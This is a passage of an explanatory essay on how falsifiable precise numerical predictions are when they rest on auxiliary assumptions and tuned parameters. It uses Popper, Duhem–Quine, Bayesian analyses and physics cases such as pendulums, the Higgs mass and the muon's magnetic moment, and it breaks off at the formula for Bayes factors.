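# Falsifiability of precise numerical predictions that rest on ad hoc assumptions

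## What it means for a precise prediction to be falsifiable

A prediction is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The philosopher Karl Popper introduced the term in the early 1930s to distinguish the statements of empirical science from other statements, and scientists have since used it to praise theories. Anyone with the right instrument can check an exact number against a measurement, but theories seldom yield exact numbers without further assumptions. Some of these assumptions may be guesses, or may have been chosen because they give the number somebody wanted. It is then unclear what the comparison with measurement tests. The problem is old in physics, and it also arises in forecasts of artificial intelligence, where formulas with fitted constants give exact figures for a system's performance and exact dates for its arrival.

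### A pendulum timed to three digits

Take a small heavy ball on a string 0.994 metres long, and ask how long it needs to swing out and back. The textbook formula is

T = 2π√(l/g)

where T is the period, l the length of the string and g the acceleration of a freely falling body. With g at 9.81 metres per second squared, the period comes to 2.00 seconds.

Lenzen and Multhauf (1966), in *Development of Gravity Pendulums in the 19th Century*, trace the formula to Newton's laws of motion and the hypothesis that a body's weight is proportional to its mass. (Their version lacks the factor 2 because they time a single swing from one side to the other.) These are the *core theory* in this case, the claims that the experimenter wants to test, as distinct from what she adds to derive a number from them.

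Getting from a core theory to an observable result can take many further claims, called *auxiliary assumptions*. For a pendulum experiment, these include the claims that the string measures 0.994 metres and that the pivot holds still. The second caused trouble. In 1875 the head of the Prussian geodetic survey told Charles Sanders Peirce, who was in Europe for the United States Coast Survey, that he doubted the stability of the stand then used for precise gravity work. Peirce pulled on the stand with a weight hung over a pulley, watched the displacement through a microscope, and calculated that the swaying required a correction of over 0.2 millimetres to the length of a pendulum that beats seconds. Swiss and Austrian observers replied that their own stands were steady enough, but Lenzen and Multhauf report that by 1877 the Swiss had confirmed Peirce's result by experiment.

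If a pendulum's string is 994 millimetres long, an error of 0.2 millimetres shifts the period by about one part in ten thousand. That is enough to make a prediction of 2.0000 seconds wrong, but not a prediction of 2.00 seconds. Other assumptions can affect even the less precise prediction. The formula holds only for small swings, and EncycloReader gives the error for a ball that swings out to 23 degrees as 1 per cent, which would turn 2.00 seconds into 2.02. Surveyors who wanted more digits had to correct for temperature, air pressure, the width of the swing and the bending of the support, according to a National Academies text on gravity measurement. So the more digits a prediction has, the more auxiliary assumptions can spoil it.

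The formula does not fix the value of g, so g is a *free parameter*, a quantity that the theory leaves open and that must be set from data or by choice. Its value also varies from place to place. In 1672 the astronomer Jean Richer took a clock that kept good time in Paris to Cayenne, in French Guiana, where it lost 2 minutes and 28 seconds a day because gravity is weaker there. physics.info works through the opposite case, in which a clock with a 0.9936-metre pendulum is moved to the pole, where g is 9.83 m/s². The period drops to 1.998 seconds, and the clock gains more than 51 minutes in thirty days. Rounded to three digits, the period is 2.00 seconds in all three places.

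Somebody therefore has to supply a value of g, and how she gets it determines whether timing the pendulum can falsify her prediction. Suppose she drops a ball in the same room, finds 9.81, and calculates a period of 2.00 seconds before anyone starts the pendulum. The measured period may then differ from her prediction. If she instead times the pendulum, solves the formula for g, and puts that g back into the formula to get the period, she is *tuning*, which means setting free parameters, or choosing a formula, so that the output agrees with a known or wanted value. Had the pendulum taken 2.10 seconds, the same procedure would have given a g of 8.90 and a "prediction" of 2.10 seconds, so no timing of this pendulum could have contradicted her result.

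Even so, the pendulum formula can still be tested after g is tuned. It predicts that a string four times as long should take twice the time to swing, whatever the value of g, so the tuning does not make this prediction any harder to refute. In *The Physicists' Philosophy of Physics*, the cosmologist Peebles (2024) treats this as a general rule in physics. If physicists adjust a parameter within the limits that other tests allow, and the fit improves, he considers that encouraging but not a demanding check. He thinks the crucial tests are of the "non-negotiable predictions" that remain after the adjustment.

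A *precise prediction* here means one that allows only a small part of the range of values thought possible beforehand. Someone who doesn't know the formula might expect a period anywhere from 1 to 3 seconds. A prediction of 2.00 seconds, read as anything between 1.995 and 2.005, covers one two-hundredth of that range. Counting decimals alone would be misleading, because someone who already knows the pendulum comes from a clock that beats seconds would find that "2.00" rules out hardly anything she still thought possible.

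### Popper's criterion

In the chapter *Falsifiability* of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) formally defines a theory as falsifiable if it is inconsistent with at least one basic statement. A basic statement is a report, true or false, of a particular fact that somebody could conceivably observe, such as "This pendulum took 2.10 seconds this morning." The basic statements that are inconsistent with a theory are its potential falsifiers.

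Newton's laws conflict with a period of 2.10 seconds only when combined with the pendulum's length, the local gravity and other conditions, since plenty of pendulums have that period. Popper notes that deducing any particular fact from a theory always requires other particular facts, the initial conditions. The theoretical physicist Sabine Hossenfelder makes the same point about modern physics on her blog, Backreaction (2019), where she writes that general relativity makes no predictions until someone specifies the number of dimensions and chooses initial conditions.

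Popper solves this problem by including the conditions in the falsifier. Suppose a theory *t* and a statement of the conditions *b₁* together entail a predicted result *b₂*. Then the statement "*b₁* and not *b₂*" contradicts *t* alone. In the pendulum case, the potential falsifier is the full report that the string measured 0.994 metres, g was 9.81, the swing was small, the pivot held still, and the period was 2.10 seconds. The core theory is falsifiable because such a report is possible, and nobody has to establish first whether the pivot actually held still.

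In *Realism and the Aim of Science* (1983), Popper insisted that falsifiability is "a purely logical affair". He distinguished this from a second sense of the word, in which a theory is falsifiable only if someone can prove conclusively that it is false. He held that no empirical theory is falsifiable in the second sense, because a defender can always avoid refutation, for instance by adding an ad hoc auxiliary hypothesis. The general difficulty of deciding which assumption to blame when a prediction fails is called the Duhem–Quine problem. Popper complained that an entire literature had grown from confusing the two senses.

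Popper's criterion depends on which reports count as possible. He gives the example of philosophers who treated "lead melts at about 335 °C" as part of the definition of lead. On their view, a metal that melted at another temperature but otherwise resembled lead would not be lead, so no measurement could refute the figure. A physicist could protect the pendulum formula in the same way, by calling a pivot "still" only when the period comes out right. Popper therefore demanded that anyone who calls a theory scientific describe, at least in part, the conditions under which they would give it up. For an exact number, this means stating a margin of error and a way to check each auxiliary assumption without relying on the predicted value.

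A prediction can be numerically precise without being falsifiable. "The period is 2.00 seconds, apart from disturbances" is unfalsifiable if the speaker sets no limit on the disturbances, because any other measured period could be blamed on them. Popper gives the similar example of the doctrine that all human action is selfish, whose defenders can find a hidden selfish motive behind any act of kindness. "Somewhere there is a pendulum with a period of exactly 2.00 seconds" is also unfalsifiable, because no search, however long, would contradict it.

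### What falsifiability leaves open

A prediction can be falsifiable even if no one can test it in practice. Hossenfelder's example is string theory, which she regards as testable in principle, although no experiment in the foreseeable future will be able to test its predictions. She thinks such predictions are still worth having because nobody knows what later instruments will make measurable.

A prediction can be falsifiable whether or not anyone has tested it, and whatever the result. The proportionality of weight and mass was falsifiable before Loránd Eötvös and later Robert Dicke tested it, and it remained falsifiable after they found no violation. The radiation formula of Rayleigh and Jeans and Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the atom failed their tests, but Popper still classed both as scientific hypotheses. He also held that a single discordant reading is not enough to declare a theory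 falsified, because the contrary effect has to be reproducible.

Some physicists avoid speaking of falsification even when a theory fails. Peebles does not include it among the four assumptions on which he thinks physics is based. Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism fails when applied to an atom, and one could call it falsified, but he prefers to call it "a demonstrably useful approximation that requires improvement". Similarly, the pendulum formula is wrong by 1 per cent at 23 degrees but still good enough for many purposes. Peebles's preference is reasonable for theories with a long record of success, but it would be too lenient for a new theory whose only achievement is a single number, because almost any wrong number could be called an approximation.

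Finally, a falsifiable prediction can still be worthless. Hossenfelder's example, in *Just because it's falsifiable doesn't mean it's good science* (2019), is "Tomorrow it will rain carrots." Anyone can check this by looking out of the window, but it has no scientific merit because nothing known about carrots or clouds gives a reason to expect it. A more precise forecast, such as exactly 3.17 carrots per square metre by noon, would exclude more outcomes but have no better grounds.

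Advocates of a larger particle collider said that it could falsify certain models of dark matter. Hossenfelder, who was criticizing their case, agreed but added that it would falsify infinitely many predictions, since physicists can always invent particles just heavy or elusive enough to have escaped every experiment so far. She wanted a reason to think any of those predictions was good. *Our Bargain* (2017), a blog post by the physicist 4gravitons, reports that she calls pursuing a theory merely because it is falsifiable "upside-down Popper". Particle physicists may dispute her low opinion of their reasons, but the logical point does not depend on it. A claim can be falsifiable because of what it excludes even if no one has grounds to believe it.

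### Three questions in one

Someone who asks whether a precise prediction is falsifiable may want to know whether the number can be wrong, what a wrong number would refute, or what a correct one would support.

The pendulum's predicted period can be wrong if g was measured with a falling ball, but not if g was calculated from the pendulum's own timing. A miss would show that at least one assumption behind the prediction is false, such as Newton's laws, the measured length, or the pivot being still, but logic alone cannot identify which. In practice, almost everyone would inspect the stand before doubting Newton's laws.

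On what a hit supports, Popper was sparing. In a passage that *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (2025) reprints, he allows only that the theory has passed for the time being and that "we have found no reason to discard it". He rejected attempts to turn success into a probability that the theory is true. Many philosophers and statisticians make the attempt all the same, and their tool is Bayes' theorem. In words: the probability of a hypothesis after the evidence equals its probability before the evidence, multiplied by how probable the hypothesis makes the evidence, and divided by how probable the evidence was overall. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis and E for the evidence:

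P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The overall probability of the evidence adds up two routes to it, one on which H is true and one on which H is false:

P(E) = P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)

Let H be the claim that the formula holds for this pendulum, and suppose that the experimenter has measured g with a falling ball and checked the other conditions. She initially gives H a probability of 0.5. Let E be a timing between 1.995 and 2.005 seconds. If H is true, she gives E a probability of 0.9, allowing for timing error. If H is false, she considers all periods between 1 and 3 seconds equally likely, so she gives E a probability of 0.005. By Bayes' theorem, observing E raises her probability for H to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.0025), or about 0.994. A timing outside the interval would have lowered it to about 0.09.

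If an experimenter calculates g from the pendulum's own timing, her prediction will match the measurement whether H is true or false. The two probabilities of E are then equal, and her probability for H stays at 0.5. In the carrot example, the test is uninformative because P(H) is so low. If the chance of carrot rain was one in a billion, a morning without it removes only one billionth of probability and teaches us almost nothing. This is why it is so easy to produce predictions that a collider could falsify.

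The figure of 0.994 depends on the alternatives the experimenter considered. She took "H is false" to mean that the period could lie anywhere in a range of two seconds. The same timing would not favor H over a rival formula that also gave 2.00 seconds. It also doesn't show whether the pivot moved, because a stand that swayed as much as Peirce's would have produced 2.00 seconds too.

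## How a number is derived from a theory and its added assumptions, and what a miss refutes

Suppose the pendulum had taken 2.10 seconds. The experimenter would then know that something behind her prediction of 2.00 seconds was wrong, but not what. Write T for the core theory (from here on T no longer means the period) and A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ for the auxiliary assumptions. Her derivation has the form

T and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ together entail N

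where N is the predicted number with its margin of error. If the measurement falls outside N, logic yields

not (T and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ)

and nothing more. Several of the claims may be false, and T need not be among them.

Early in the twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem wrote that a physicist can only test a whole group of hypotheses, and that after a failed prediction "experiment does not show him the one that must be changed" (quoted in Mayo, 1997, *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*). In 1951 the American logician W. V. Quine extended the claim from physics to all knowledge, even logic and mathematics, writing that hypotheses are tested against data "as a corporate body" (cited in Gershman, 2019). Popper's definition of falsifiability avoids the difficulty by including the conditions in the falsifier, but that does not help an experimenter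 who has a reading of 2.10 seconds and doesn't know whether the conditions held.

### Dividing the blame

Experimenters don't suspect every assumption equally, and Bayes' theorem lets them quantify their suspicions. Suppose an experimenter gives T a probability of 0.70 and a single auxiliary assumption A a probability of 0.50. She treats the two as independent, so learning whether one is true would not change her probability for the other. Ignoring measurement error, the miss could not have happened if both were true. She considers this particular miss equally likely in the three remaining cases.

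| Core theory T | Assumption A | Probability before the miss | Probability after the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.35 | 0 |
| true | false | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| false | true | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| false | false | 0.15 | 0.23 |

The miss eliminates the top row. The other rows made up 0.65 of the probability, so she divides each by 0.65. T falls from 0.70 to 0.54, while A, which was the weaker claim to begin with, falls from 0.50 to 0.23. The general formula is

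P(T | miss) = P(T) × (1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(T) × P(A))

Now suppose that she had checked A beforehand and raised its probability to 0.95. The same miss then lowers the probability of T to 0.10 and that of A to 0.85. If she were certain of A, the probability of T would fall to zero, which is refutation in the textbook sense. If she thought A almost certainly false, the probability of T would hardly change. These cases differ only in the work she had done on A. A miss counts heavily against the core theory when the experimenter has strongly supported the auxiliary assumptions with evidence other than the prediction itself.

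A can be less independent of T than it seems. An experimenter who finds g by dropping a ball uses Newton's laws to calculate it, so if those laws fail, her value of g is also in doubt. She can still use the formula if she replaces P(A) with P(A | T), the probability of A given T.

The result also depends on the assumption that the miss is equally likely in all three remaining cases. A rival theory might have predicted the value she observed, making that value ten times as likely if T is false. In that case, even with A unchecked at 0.50, the probability of T falls to 0.10, as far as it did when she secured A.

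The philosopher Jon Dorling worked the best-known example in 1979, and Mayo reproduces his numbers. Astronomers had used Newtonian theory, with the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction is too weak to matter, to calculate how the Moon's motion should speed up over the centuries. The result conflicted with observation. Dorling gave the theory a probability of 0.9 and the assumption 0.6. He also supposed that the observed value was fifty times as probable if tidal friction mattered as it was if friction was negligible and Newtonian theory was false. On these numbers, the probability of the theory falls from 0.9 to 0.897, and that of the assumption falls from 0.6 to 0.003. If he had made the observed value equally probable in both cases, the theory would have dropped to 0.78 and the assumption to 0.13. The very small drop in the theory's probability thus depends on Dorling's judgment that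 no plausible rival theory would have led anyone to expect the anomaly.

### Objections to the calculation

Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, thinks this doesn't solve Duhem's problem. She points out that if we swap the probabilities we assign to Newton's theory and the auxiliary assumption, the same theorem leads us to blame the theory. The calculation shows what a scientist with certain beliefs should conclude, but Duhem asked which hypothesis is actually at fault.

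She also doubts the inputs. A prior of 0.9 for Newton's theory leaves 0.1 for all the alternatives combined, including those nobody has thought of, and the philosopher Abner Shimony had advised giving the hypotheses under study fairly low priors for that reason. The probability of the anomaly is even more questionable, because a scientist who already knows the result has to imagine how strongly they would have expected it beforehand.

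In Mayo's view, scientists settle such cases by testing the suspected assumption separately, with a procedure that would probably expose an error if there were one, rather than by relying on how strongly they believe the core theory. Peirce's check on the swaying gravity stand fits her description, since he could make it without an opinion about Newton's laws.

Michael Strevens, a Bayesian, argues in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against anyone who holds that the problem has no solution, and he offers another. Not all Bayesians have followed him. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis* compares his model with Dorling's and favors Dorling's. According to a Popperian reply, *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010), scientists can measure how well an auxiliary assumption has stood up to its own tests and use that to decide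 what to do after a failed prediction, without assigning probabilities to beliefs.

Mayo is right that we learn nothing about pivots or tides from the theorem. It is better used before the experiment, to work out how much a check would help. Raising the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.95 turned a miss that barely counted against T into one that nearly refuted it, and an experimenter can learn that before she spends a day working on the stand. The two camps agree more on practical advice than their dispute suggests, since both want the auxiliary assumptions tested on their own.

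### Error bars with conditions attached

Real derivations use more than one auxiliary assumption. If a theorist needs five independent assumptions, each with a 0.8 probability of being true, the probability that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

She publishes her number with a 95 per cent interval, which usually means 95 per cent if the assumptions hold. The interval covers the uncertainties she can calculate, such as rounding, neglected small terms and errors in measured inputs, but not the chance that one of the five assumptions is false. Even if her core theory is true, the probability that all five assumptions hold and the interval contains the measured value is only 0.33 × 0.95, or 0.31. The total probability that the interval contains the value may be higher, because a false assumption can still happen to give a number in the right place.

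A miss by such a prediction is only weak evidence against the theory or any one of its assumptions. If T has a probability of 0.70 beforehand, a miss lowers it to 0.61 and lowers each of the five assumptions from 0.80 to 0.74. The theorist would have to raise the probability of each assumption to about 0.99 for a miss to damage T as much as it does with the single well-checked assumption.

The five assumptions may also be true or false together. If one piece of evidence supports all of them, their joint probability could be as high as 0.8, and multiplying their separate probabilities would overstate the doubt. Multiplying can also understate the doubt, because a theorist can list only the assumptions she has noticed.

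### A Higgs mass from the sign of a correction

Shaposhnikov and Wetterich (2009) predicted in *Asymptotic safety of gravity and the Higgs boson mass* that the Higgs boson would have a mass of about 126 GeV, three years before physicists at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) discovered it. (GeV is a unit of energy that particle physicists also use for mass; a proton's mass is a little under 1 GeV.) Their core theory was asymptotic safety, the conjecture that the strengths of gravity and the other forces remain finite at arbitrarily high energies, so that the theory never breaks down. They combined it with the Standard Model, the accepted theory of all known particles and of every force except gravity, and assumed that no new physics appears between the energies of present experiments and about 10¹⁹ GeV, where gravity becomes important for single particles.

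The Higgs mass depends on a quantity λ, the strength with which the Higgs field acts on itself, and λ changes with energy. Above 10¹⁹ GeV the main influence on it is gravity, which makes λ vary as

λ ∝ kᴬ

where k is the energy and A is a number that depends on gravity. The calculations available in 2009 gave A ≈ 2.6. With that value, λ shrinks about 400-fold each time the energy drops by a factor of ten, so it is practically zero by the time k has come down to 10¹⁹ GeV. Below that energy gravity drops out and the known equations of the Standard Model take over. The top quark, the heaviest known particle, then pushes λ up from zero again. At the energies of present experiments, λ reaches a value that corresponds to a Higgs mass of

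m_H = 126.3 + 4.1 × (m_t − 171.2)/2.1 − 1.5 × (α_s − 0.1176)/0.002 GeV

where m_t is the mass of the top quark in GeV and α_s is the strength of the strong nuclear force. Shaposhnikov and Wetterich put the theoretical uncertainty at 2.2 GeV.

The size of A hardly matters, because any reasonably large positive value drives λ to zero. Shaposhnikov and Wetterich could therefore derive a precise number from a poorly known theory. *Status update* (2022) contrasts this with the masses of particles such as quarks, for which the predictions from asymptotic safety are much less certain. But if A is negative, gravity no longer forces λ to zero, and they could only narrow the Higgs mass to between 126 and about 174 GeV.

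Schücker's compilation *Higgs-mass predictions* (2007), which he kept updating, lists the two versions as 126.3 ± 2.2 GeV with the sign assumption and 150 ± 24 GeV without it. This notation makes them look like two measurements of different quality, but in the original paper the wider version is an interval with no preferred value, and 150 is its midpoint.

One assumption about a sign narrowed a range of 47 GeV to a few GeV. Existing calculations supported it, and *Quantum Gravity from dynamical metric fluctuations* (2023) cites eight papers that report the sign the prediction requires. The prediction also requires gravity to weaken the top quark's coupling to the Higgs field at very high energies, and here the published calculations disagreed. Shaposhnikov and Wetterich assumed the sign they needed because the opposite one would leave the top quark without mass. They based this assumption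 on an observation of the top quark, not of the Higgs.

The ± 2.2 is a conditional error bar of the kind just described. It assumes the signs and omits the experimental error in the top quark's mass, though each extra GeV of top mass adds about 2 GeV to the predicted Higgs mass. In 2012 Shaposhnikov and three co-authors redid the calculation in *Higgs boson mass and new physics* (Bezrukov, Kalmykov et al., 2012). They used a newer top mass of 172.9 GeV and got 129 ± 6 GeV, this time including the errors in the measured inputs at two standard deviations. The 2009 formula also gives 129.0 GeV with the new inputs, because two changes to the calculation nearly cancelled by chance. Correcting mistakes they had found in the earlier work raised the result by 0.7 GeV, and using more accurate equations lowered it by 0.9 GeV.

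The LHC experiments found the Higgs at about 125 GeV, within the range of 126.3 ± 2.2 GeV that theorists had published well before the discovery. The match is less clear for later versions of the same calculation. Kwapisz (2019), in *Asymptotic safety, the Higgs mass and beyond the Standard Model physics*, gives about 130 GeV, and *Quantum Gravity from dynamical metric fluctuations* gives 132 GeV. *Asymptotic safety of gravity with matter* (2022) still counts the prediction as a success, but places it a few GeV above the measured mass. By the 2012 formula, a Higgs mass of 125 GeV requires a top quark mass of about 170.9 GeV, 2 GeV below the value used that year. *Asymptotically safe quantum gravity and its phenomenology* (2026) concludes that physicists need a more accurate top mass before they can decide whether the prediction matches the data. That seems right, since the 2009 prediction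 came so close partly because it used a low value for the top quark mass.

Even a confirmed hit would not single out asymptotic safety. Shaposhnikov and Wetterich themselves note that the result needs only two ingredients, a λ close to zero at about 10¹⁹ GeV and Standard Model behavior below it, and that many other theories could supply both. Colin Froggatt and Holger Nielsen had reached the same condition in the 1990s by a completely different argument. (Schücker's list has dozens of further predictions, and a later section takes up what such crowding does to the value of a hit.)

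If the LHC had found the Higgs at 150 GeV, that would have counted against the sign assumption, and the wider version of the prediction would have survived. A Higgs below about 111 GeV would have excluded both versions. But Bezrukov and colleagues write that such a light Higgs would have been an undisputed argument for new physics at intermediate energies, so it would have counted against the assumption that there is none. Kwapisz gives a smaller example, in which adding one new particle, a heavy relative of the Z boson, lowers the prediction to the measured mass. The prediction was precise and anyone could check it, but it mostly tested the auxiliary assumptions, and no value the LHC was likely to find would have done much to refute asymptotic safety itself.

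### A discrepancy that moved to an input

The muon is a heavier relative of the electron and, like the electron, acts as a tiny magnet. A simple version of quantum theory gives its magnetic strength, g, as exactly 2. Short-lived quantum fluctuations around the muon raise g slightly, and physicists call the quantity (g − 2)/2 the muon's anomalous magnetic moment. Undiscovered particles would also contribute to these fluctuations, so a mismatch between the predicted and measured values could reveal them.

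*The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aoyama, Asmussen and colleagues, 2020) gives the first prediction agreed by the Muon g−2 Theory Initiative, an international group of physicists. In units of 10⁻¹¹, the prediction is 116,591,810 ± 43. *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon* (Hertzog and Hoferichter, 2025) reports a measured average of 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5, which includes the last results from an experiment at Fermilab. The gap is about 260, nearly six times the combined error. If the 2020 error bar had covered every possible source of error in the prediction, this gap would be strong evidence against the Standard Model.

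The prediction had changed by the time the Fermilab experiment finished. *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) gives an updated value of 116,592,033 ± 62. The difference between the measured and predicted values is now 38 ± 63, so the two agree within the uncertainty.

The Standard Model was the same in both years, but one input changed. This was the leading contribution from fluctuations that involve quarks, known as hadronic vacuum polarization. In 2020 the group had inferred it from experiments that collide electrons with positrons and count the particles that come out. A new measurement of this kind, by the CMD-3 experiment, then disagreed with the older ones so badly that Aliberti and colleagues could not combine the results in a meaningful way. They turned to lattice QCD, which simulates the strong force on a grid of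 points in space and time and had become precise enough to give the contribution to about 0.9 per cent.

Here T is the Standard Model and A is the value of this one contribution. The miss refuted the combination of T with the 2020 version of A, and physicists have since given up that version of A. They had reasons that don't depend on the muon, since the collision experiments contradicted one another and a second method had matured. But they haven't shown what, if anything, was wrong with the older collision data. Aliberti and colleagues call resolving the conflict between the experiments a key element of their future work. If the older data turned out to be right, the discrepancy could return.

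The present agreement is also a weaker test than the old disagreement seemed to be, because the prediction's error bar grew from 43 to 62. Hertzog and Hoferichter estimate that an undiscovered particle of about 1,000 GeV, with couplings of ordinary strength, would typically shift the muon's value by about 7, which is about a ninth of the theoretical error. They want the prediction to become four times more precise, to match the experiment's precision. A different input, the fine-structure constant, is holding up the equivalent test for the electron, because the best measurements of it disagree by 5.5 standard deviations.

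### Whether our universe is typical

Physicists could re-examine the suspect input in the muon case, but Lee Smolin's theory of cosmological natural selection needs an auxiliary assumption that is much harder to examine. Smolin proposed that every black hole produces a new universe, whose physical constants differ slightly and at random from those of its parent. Universes with many black holes therefore produce many new universes, so after enough generations most universes should have constants that are nearly optimal for making black holes.

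In *Is there a Darwinian Evolution of the Cosmos?*, Vaas separates these premises from the further assumption that our own universe is typical. The premises alone describe a universe picked at random from the whole collection, so Smolin needs this assumption to predict anything about ours. His prediction is that most small changes to the constants we observe would reduce the number of black holes. He considered this testable because astrophysicists can try to calculate what stars would do if, for instance, a particle were slightly heavier.

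Suppose they found several changes that would clearly produce more black holes. Smolin could give up the births and the mutations, or he could conclude that we live in an unusual universe. Nobody can sample other universes, so the typicality assumption would keep whatever probability he gave it. If that were 0.50, most of the blame would fall on it, as it did on A in the first example. Vaas's wording makes the assumption even harder to test. He explains that a typical universe is one that is "nearly optimal for black hole formation", which is almost the predicted result itself and leaves little to check separately.

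### The pendulum that fell over

John Wentworth, who writes on the forum LessWrong, argues in *The Parable Of The Fallen Pendulum—Part 2* that failed predictions can test a theory even if a theorist can always blame an assumption. In his story, physics students calculate a period of 3.6 seconds for a pendulum, but the stand tips over and the apparatus lands on the floor. The students claim to have strong evidence against Newtonian mechanics and dismiss the professor's protests as excuses made in hindsight.

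The professor asks them to find the step at which the calculation failed. Perhaps a force was missing from the diagram, g was not 9.8, the upper end of the string moved, or force did not equal mass times acceleration. The students check the video and find that force equals mass times acceleration throughout and g is as expected, but the string went slack and its upper end moved a long way. The calculation failed only in its assumptions about this particular stand, and the parts that physicists use everywhere held up.

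The professor concludes that a precise prediction has an unstated second part, which is that if the number is wrong, one or a few of the inputs are wrong, probably not most of them, and some are more likely to be wrong than others. This second part can fail too. If the students had found that the stand stood firm, the string stayed taut and the diagram included every force, only the explanations the professor had ranked as least likely would have remained. The test doesn't end even if the number is correct. A period of 3.6 seconds with a slack string would have been a problem for Newtonian mechanics.

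The ranking can be expressed as prior probabilities. If Newton's laws have a prior of 0.999 and the assumption that the string's upper end is fixed has a prior of 0.95, the formula for a miss lowers the probability of the laws to 0.98 and that of the fixed end to 0.02. The students' checks then test each possible cause of the miss separately, as Mayo asks.

The argument requires that the assumptions that might be responsible for a miss can be tested. It works for the pendulum and, with more effort, for the muon's hadronic contribution, but it offers little help with the typicality of the universe. Wentworth also admits in a footnote that his story is tidier than real research, because every follow-up experiment in it gave the expected answer and none raised new puzzles.

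His readers focused on the weak point, that the professor produced his ranked list after the stand had fallen. One worried about "theory-gurus" who claim to have elaborate models and use the hidden parts to explain away any failure. Another replied that ordinary students would have said in advance that a toppled stand proves nothing about the period, so the professor had not made up the ranking. Someone else suggested testing this by asking students elsewhere who had not heard about the accident.

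## How precision makes a test harder to pass and how tuning makes it easier

A failed prediction counts against a core theory only to the extent that the experimenter has established the other assumptions behind the prediction. A successful prediction supports the theory more strongly if it could easily have failed.

Suppose a theorist predicts 10.0 for some quantity, and a laboratory then measures 10.2 ± 0.5. The prediction agrees with the measurement, but if her theory contains a constant she was free to choose, and other choices would have given 3 or 45, she may have chosen the value that gives 10.0 because she had a fair idea of what the laboratory would find. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed several ways to measure a prediction's risk of failing, and their proposals differ most on tuned numbers.

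### What a theory forbids

Popper held that a theory has more content the more observations it rules out, and that it is more testable than another if it rules out everything the other does and more. The claim that planets move in circles is therefore more testable than the claim that they move in ellipses. A circle is a special kind of ellipse, so the first claim rules out every orbit that the second does, as well as all the ellipses that aren't circles. By the same reasoning, a prediction of 10.0 ± 0.1 is more testable than one of 10 ± 1, which is more testable than "somewhere above zero".

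This works only when one set of forbidden results contains the other. No parabola is a circle, so the method cannot rank the claim that an orbit is parabolic against the claim that it is circular. For such cases Popper proposed counting the observations needed for a refutation. An astronomer who has seen a comet in three places can always draw a circle through them, so only a fourth sighting can refute the claim that its orbit is circular. A parabola can be fitted to four points and an ellipse to five. Each additional free parameter therefore raises the number of observations needed to refute the theory by one.

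Popper ranks a theory as more testable the more it forbids, so Newton's laws combined with an absurd prediction, such as that it will rain carrots, are more testable than Newton's laws alone. This is harmless as long as nobody mistakes testability for support, and Popper did not. The ranking also ignores whether anybody expected the forbidden results. A theory that forbids only pendulum periods longer than an hour rules out infinitely many values, but a clockmaker would learn nothing from its success because no clockmaker expects such periods.

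### Rain in April

The American psychologist Paul Meehl, an admirer of Popper, built his case on what people expect without the theory. In a 1978 paper he imagined offering his readers a theory of the weather. If he predicts that it will rain at some time next April, and it does, they will not be impressed. If he predicts rain on seven days and it rains on seven, they may call it luck. If he names the seven days correctly they will start to take an interest, and if he also gets the amounts right they will think he is on to something. There are 2,035,800 ways to choose seven days out of thirty, so someone guessing blindly would name the right set about once in two million tries. (Wet days tend to come together, so a guesser who knew that could do somewhat better.)

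Meehl was complaining about his own field, where a typical theory predicts only that one group will score higher than another. He had argued in 1967 that better experiments make such a theory easier to confirm. Almost everything about people is at least slightly related to everything else, so a large enough sample will show a difference between almost any two groups, and a worthless theory has about an even chance of predicting the direction correctly. In a later paper he reported that he and David Lykken had compared 15 items in pairs, using questionnaires from about 57,000 Minnesota high school students, and that all 105 pairs showed a statistically significant relation. In physics, by contrast, theories predict values, so a better instrument narrows the range of readings consistent with a theory.

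Meehl also suggested an index for scoring a theory's performance:

score = (1 − I/S) × (1 − D/S)

Here S is the range of values thought possible, I is the width of the range the theory tolerates, and D is how far the result falls outside the tolerated range. On a scale from 0 to 100, a prediction of 10 ± 1 and a reading of 12 give a score of 0.98 × 0.99, or 0.97. A prediction of "below 50" scores only 0.50 for the same reading, although it was right. Meehl wanted this result because he thought a narrow miss by a bold theory was more impressive than a hit by a vague one. But the index is too lenient, because a reading of 40 would still give the prediction of 10 ± 1 a score of 0.70, however precise the measurement was.

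His contrast between directions and numbers also needs some qualification, because the risk of a prediction depends on what people already expect. Predicting 10.0 is safe when everyone expects about 10, and even a prediction of direction alone is risky when everyone expects the opposite.

### What the test would have caught

Mayo's criterion applies to the test procedure as well as the prediction. A claim passes a *severe test* if the data agree with it and the test would probably have produced worse agreement had the claim been false. Suppose the laboratory counts any reading from 9 to 11 as a hit for 10.0, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the true value were 12, the probability of a hit would be only 2 per cent. If it were 10.5, the probability would be 84 per cent. A hit is therefore good evidence against 12 but almost none against 10.5, and testing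 10.0 severely against a rival prediction of 10.5 would require a more precise instrument.

If the theorist adjusts her constant to fit the reading after seeing it, her theory cannot disagree with the reading and so has passed no test. The reading may still be a severe test of a claim about the constant's value. If the theory is true, a reading of 10.2 would have been very improbable had the constant had the value that gives 15, so she has learned something about the constant. But she would be wrong to count the same agreement as support for the theory as a whole.

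### What flexibility costs

Bayesians measure the penalty for allowing more outcomes by comparing a theory with a rival. The blog post *Ockham's Razor with Polyhedral Dice* illustrates this with three dice, which have 6, 12 and 60 sides. Someone rolls one of them out of sight and reports a 5. All three could have produced it, but the probability is 1/6 with the first die, 1/12 with the second and 1/60 with the third. The report therefore favors the six-sided die over the others by factors of 2 and 10, whereas a report of 8 would have ruled that die out.

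These ratios are Bayes factors. A *Bayes factor* is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. To see what it does, write Bayes' theorem once for each hypothesis and divide the first equation by the second. The overall probability of the evidence cancels, which leaves

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

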